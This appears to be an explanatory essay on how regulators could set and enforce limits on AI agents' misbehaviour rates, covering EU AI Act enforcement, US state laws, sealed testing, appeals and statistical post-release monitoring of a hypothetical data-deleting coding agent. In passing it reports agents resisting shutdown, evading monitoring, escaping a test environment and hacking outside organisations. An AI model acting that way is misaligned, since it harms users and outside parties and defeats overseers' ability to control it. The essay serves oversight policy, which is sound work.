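Apollo's staff can examine models inside OpenAI only because OpenAI agreed to it. In the EU, a regulator has been able to demand such access since August 2026, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety policy. But as of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American state laws set a maximum misbehaviour rate, so the only numerical limits a company has to meet are those it sets itself.

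### What EU law asks for before release

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of these models: test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that testing should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market, but none of these duties includes a pass mark.

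A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way of meeting them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta hasn't (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, says that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

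Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives in full, is the part closest to a release limit. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For every systemic risk, it normally has to define measurable *risk tiers*, including at least one that its model has not reached. It compares the model with these criteria, allowing a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

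Companies must define the tiers by capabilities and may add propensities, so the Code permits a misbehaviour limit but does not require one. The Code does list ten propensities as possible sources of risk, including power-seeking, "lawlessness" and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Companies must also describe their model's propensities in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A company could report that its agent resists shutdown in 1 of 1,000 runs and still release it under tiers defined only by capabilities, provided the company could justify calling the risk acceptable.

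The Code doesn't set the size of the safety margin either. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for uncertainties, including the accuracy of similar past assessments. A factor of five would cover most of the errors in OpenAI's simulated deployment, but the Code doesn't require any such calculation. A company may estimate a risk in a single word, such as "moderate". Tests must be rigorous, and the glossary mentions adequate samples and statistical power but sets no minimum for either.

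Setting the criteria in advance does less than CSET thinks to stop companies from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release something. The Code requires a company to have approved its framework at least two weeks before release, but doesn't forbid it from revising the criteria after early test results, as long as a changelog explains what changed and why. The AI Office would see the changelog, but the public might not, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

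### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

The office can require documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text applies this maximum to every offence, although Christoph gives a lower one for withholding information or access.

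The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure, which gives the Commission more power than most outside testers could hope for. The Commission can demand the model's weights, the use of the computers that run it, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, which would stop the developer from keeping a copy of secret scenarios. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if the developer appears to have broken the Act.

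Those powers could make a misbehaviour limit binding without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, a developer under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. For example, a developer might commit to keeping the rate at which its agent evades monitoring below 1 in 10,000, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer missed that limit. This wouldn't work for a limit on ordinary file loss, which is probably not a systemic risk.

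The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Some questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about agents that had hacked outside organisations over the summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

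Regulators need enough staff to use their legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100. Uuk describes an open letter that criticises the reliance on companies' own declarations for the most demanding duties and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

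### American laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

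This can turn a voluntary limit into an enforceable one. Suppose the developer of the coding agent promises in its framework not to release any version that deletes data in more than 1 of 10,000 sessions, then releases one despite measuring a rate of 3 in 10,000 in its own tests. The attorney general could act on the broken promise without waiting for a catastrophe. The law requires companies to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't require a limit on deletions, so such a limit would be enforceable only if the company chose to include it in its framework.

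New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal test results could find broken promises that outsiders would not see.

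The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. Auditors can check compliance with a misbehaviour limit only if the company has such a limit.

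### The incentive to stay vague

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. If a company's framework sets a misbehavior limit of 1 in 10,000, a prosecutor only has to compare that limit with the test result. Proving a violation is much harder if the framework commits the company only to an "overall judgment", because the prosecutor has to show that the company didn't really make one.

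xAI's removal of its two numerical limits in June 2026 fits this explanation, but doesn't prove it. The company had kept both in the framework it wrote for California's law six months earlier, so the law alone didn't drive them out. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes a deletion visible, though a company can satisfy the rule with a fairly bland reason.

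The fines are probably a minor consideration. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could cost more, and a vague policy makes both easier to avoid.

A regulator can remove much of the incentive by prescribing what a framework must contain. If every developer has to state a behaviour, a number and a statistical test, leaving them out becomes a violation too. The regulator could also keep an old limit in force until the company has tested the same model under the old and new rules and published both results. Christoph notes that companies that sign the EU's Code can expect fewer requests for information than non-signatories, and a regulator could reward precision by offering similar relief to companies with a testable limit.

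### What an enforceable limit would need

Before a regulator can enforce a limit, it has to settle many details that company policies leave open. The EU already has rules on some of them, as this comparison for the imaginary coding agent shows.

| Part of the rule | For the coding agent | Nearest EU provision |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version and settings | The exact weights, system prompt, tools and approval settings | Companies describe each version and give the system prompt |
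| Tester with access | An independent auditor using the developer's computers | The Commission can demand as much access as employees have |
| Sealed test | Sessions opened after the developer submits the agent, plus secret stress tests | Companies may not train on outside evaluators' tests without permission |
| Decision rule | Pass with at most 12 deletions in 194,400 runs | None |
| Retest and appeal | One retest, and a panel for disputed results | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and court review of fines |
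| Graded consequences | Full release, limited release or no release | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Updates | A new test after any change that could affect deletions | A new assessment before a material change reaches the market |

The auditor can record which version of the agent was tested by computing a *hash* of its files, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. Comparing this with the hash of the released product shows whether users are getting the version that passed. The auditor can also publish a hash of the test plan and the list of scenarios before testing. Nobody can work out the scenarios from the hash, but the auditor can use it in a later dispute to prove that they stayed the same.

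Graded consequences make the result depend less on one or two deletions. An agent at the limit would average about 19.4 deletions in 194,400 runs. The rule could allow full release with up to 12 deletions, a limited release with 13 to 19, and no release with 20 or more. A limited release might cover a tenth of users, all with automatic backups, much as the FDA let promising diabetes drugs onto the market while a larger trial continued. Under this rule, an agent at half the limit would be denied release in about 0.3% of tests, and an agent at twice the limit would get a full or limited release in about 1 of 3,000 tests.

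Updates need a rule because developers change their products constantly, and even a small change, such as removing a passage from Claude Code's prompt, as researchers did, can greatly raise the misbehaviour rate. But if even a spelling correction required the full test of 194,400 runs, developers would put off useful repairs. Instead, the developer could register each change, and the auditor could run a small stress test on the old and new versions, followed by the full test if the results clearly differed. Developers could release urgent security fixes immediately and have them tested afterwards.

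### Secret tests and the right to contest a result

With 13 deletions, the agent has one too many for full release. If the user had given permission in one of those sessions and the auditor missed it, the developer has lost full release because of a mistake. The developer can't find that mistake without seeing the failed runs, but if it sees the scenarios, it could train the next version on them.

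The conflict is mild for tests drawn from ordinary use. The auditor can show the developer all 13 failed sessions, with personal details removed, because the next test will use new sessions. The conflict is much harder to resolve for stress tests because their scenarios take a long time to write.

The EU's procedural regulation offers a workable model, although the Commission designed it for business secrets. Before any fine is imposed, the company receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full documents, under terms that forbid sharing the contents with the company. For the coding agent, these experts could rerun the failed scenarios, check the grading and tell the developer only that, say, two of the 13 decisions were wrong.

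Under this arrangement, the developer has to trust experts who can't fully explain their advice, and those experts may remember enough of the test to help the developer later. The auditor should therefore retire any scenario the experts have seen. The regulation also excludes the Commission's internal documents from inspection, and it isn't clear whether a secret test would count as one. An AI rule should settle this explicitly, because a company can hardly defend itself against a score if nobody on its side can examine the test.

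The developer should be able to appeal if the auditor tested the wrong version, used faulty equipment or misgraded a run. A panel should decide disputed runs without knowing how close the agent is to the pass mark. It should also re-examine a sample of the runs that counted in the developer's favour, because otherwise appeals could only improve the score. The agent should stay off the market during the appeal, and the panel should have a deadline, so that neither side gains by delaying.

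A retest is the remedy for failures caused by bad luck. An agent whose true deletion rate is half the limit fails the 194,400-run test 18% of the time by chance. The rule could allow two attempts, each with a false-pass risk of 2.5%, keeping the total within 5%. Each attempt would then need about 247,000 runs, with up to 15 deletions allowed. The same agent would still fail about 18% of single attempts, but it would fail both only about 3% of the time.

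### How much testing a regulator can justify

EU law requires regulators' actions to be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, posted on RAND's website) divides this requirement into three conditions. A measure must be suitable, which means it achieves a legitimate aim with at least minimal effectiveness. It must be necessary, which means no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, which means its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

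For the coding agent, a test of 10,000 runs would be inexpensive but unsuitable, because even a perfect result couldn't show with 95% confidence that the agent met a limit of 1 in 10,000. The full test of 194,400 runs could show that. But a developer whose agent misbehaves at a tenth of the limit might object that the full test is unnecessary, since the agent would pass a sequential test after about 70,000 runs on average. That would be a good argument, and the regulator should probably offer the sequential test.

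Whether a test is worth its cost depends on the harm it could prevent. At a dollar a run, the full test costs $194,400. If it kept an agent with twice the permitted rate out of use for a year, it would prevent 730,000 deletions, at about 27 cents each. An agent with access to live databases could need 110 million runs, which are harder to justify. A large company might afford them, but the regulator should let a small one restrict what its agent can delete instead of running the test.

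Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators have no established method for deciding when a required evaluation is proportionate. Courts give regulators some discretion in complex cases. A regulator that publishes its calculation will find it easier to defend the test than a regulator that only asks for the "state of the art".

### Measuring the rate after release

After release, an auditor can apply the pre-release test's definition of misbehavior and its grading to real sessions. This checks whether the test predicted the rate users experience, just as a road test checks a car's laboratory result. It can also reveal later changes in the agent or in the work people give it.

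Suppose the coding agent deletes users' data in exactly 1 in 10,000 sessions, and the auditor grades 50,000 of its 10 million daily sessions, or 0.5%. The auditor will find five deletions a day on average. If an update doubles the rate, the average rises to ten, and users lose data 2,000 times a day instead of 1,000. An alarm set at ten would be too sensitive, because an unchanged agent would trigger it on about 3% of days, or roughly once a month.

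A better method is to add up the evidence from several days with a running score, which statisticians call a *cumulative sum* or CUSUM:

new score = previous score + (0.693 × deletions found that day) − 5

If the result is negative, the auditor resets it to zero. The figure 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, because each deletion is twice as likely at the doubled rate, and 5 is the number of extra deletions that the doubled rate would produce in the daily sample. An alarm at a score of 6.9 limits false alarms to an average of at most one in 1,000 days. The auditor would notice the doubling after about four days:

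| New rate per 10,000 sessions | Deletions in the daily sample | Average time until the alarm | Extra deletions among all users by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | Several months | Tens of thousands |
| 2 | 10 | About 4 days | About 4,000 |
| 3 | 15 | About 2 days | About 4,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 day | About 9,000 |

A small rise can do the most damage because it goes unnoticed for so long. To catch a 20% increase, the auditor should also compare longer periods. About a month of samples would give an 80% chance of noticing it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Grading more sessions also helps. An auditor who graded 500,000 sessions a day would detect a doubled rate on the first day about 96% of the time.

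The workload for human reviewers is manageable. If the AI grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean sessions, as in the earlier example, they will have about 55 flagged sessions to read each day, plus a sample of the unflagged ones. The developer should add the time grading takes to the four days. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because some business customers will not let anyone read their sessions. The auditor should report what share of use the sample leaves out.

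After an alarm, the auditor knows that the rate has probably risen, but not why. Users may have started giving the agent riskier work. In OpenAI's study, the rates often varied more from week to week than between models. To find the cause, the auditor can replay an older, fixed set of sessions with the current agent. If the rate in these has risen too, the agent or its software has probably changed; otherwise, new kinds of work are the likelier cause. Users lose their files either way, so the developer should limit the damage while the auditor investigates.

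### From an alarm to a withdrawal

The EU's Code calls for companies to keep monitoring their models after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding faults, and logging that protects privacy. It also calls for them to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. But it doesn't specify how many sessions to sample or what result should raise an alarm.

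Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company would have to send a report if the coding agent wiped a hospital's records. But if the agent deleted the holiday photographs of an extra 1,000 people every day, there may be no single loss serious enough to report, even though the agent was at twice its limit. A rule on rates should therefore require companies to report the alarm itself, for example within 72 hours.

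The developer also needs to know in advance what it must do at each level. At the first alarm, it could make the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything. If the estimated rate stayed above the limit for a week, it would have to restore the previous version or restrict the agent to project folders. If the lower confidence bound on the rate were above the limit, which would be strong evidence of a breach, it would have to withdraw the agent until a new version passed the full test. The developer would face a fine only if it hid the results or ignored the rule, because a fine for the deletions themselves would give it a reason not to look for them.

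A company that runs the agent on its own servers can do most of this within hours, far faster than a carmaker can recall its cars. When a journalist asked about the rogue agents in September, a spokesperson for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Models that a company uses only itself

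A limit on release doesn't cover unreleased models. It might even encourage a company to use a model that failed the test for internal coding. Such a model would have fewer users, but it would often have access to more valuable systems. If 5,000 engineers each opened 100 sessions a day, an agent at the limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions would delete company data 50 times a day, possibly including the records of its own tests.

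The AI Act is weakest before a model goes on the market, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until then (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). In one of the summer's incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The Code's signatories still agree to manage risks during development and to stop using a model themselves if the risk is unacceptable, but it is uncertain whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking that promise before release.

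California's law requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Companies must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. The law doesn't require a misbehaviour rate. A regulator that wanted one could make the limit apply as soon as a model gets access to real systems, whether or not customers can use it. The company could meet a looser limit while the model works on copies of its data, and a stricter one before the model touches the originals.

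### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model. An order to withdraw the model can stop the official downloads but not the use of existing copies. The developer can't restore an earlier version on other people's computers or sample their sessions. Users can also remove the system prompt, the filters and some of the safety training.

The auditor should test the weights without any protection that a user could easily remove, and again after modest retraining of the kind users are likely to do. If the agent stays under its limit only because of a careful system prompt, the developer could offer it as a hosted service but shouldn't publish the weights based on that result.

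Publishing the weights later would give the auditor time to find problems. The Code lists this as an example of a safeguard, along with gradually widening access as monitoring results come in. The coding agent's developer could host the agent for a month, then release the weights if the rate in real sessions stayed well under the limit. During that month the auditor would grade 1.5 million sessions, enough to detect fairly small differences from the test result.

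The limit should also be lower for an open-weight model, because a mistake lasts longer. If a hosted agent's deletion rate doubles, monitoring can end the problem after about four days and 4,000 extra deletions. If people used an open-weight agent just as much and kept using a faulty version for a year, the same fault would cause 365,000 extra deletions.
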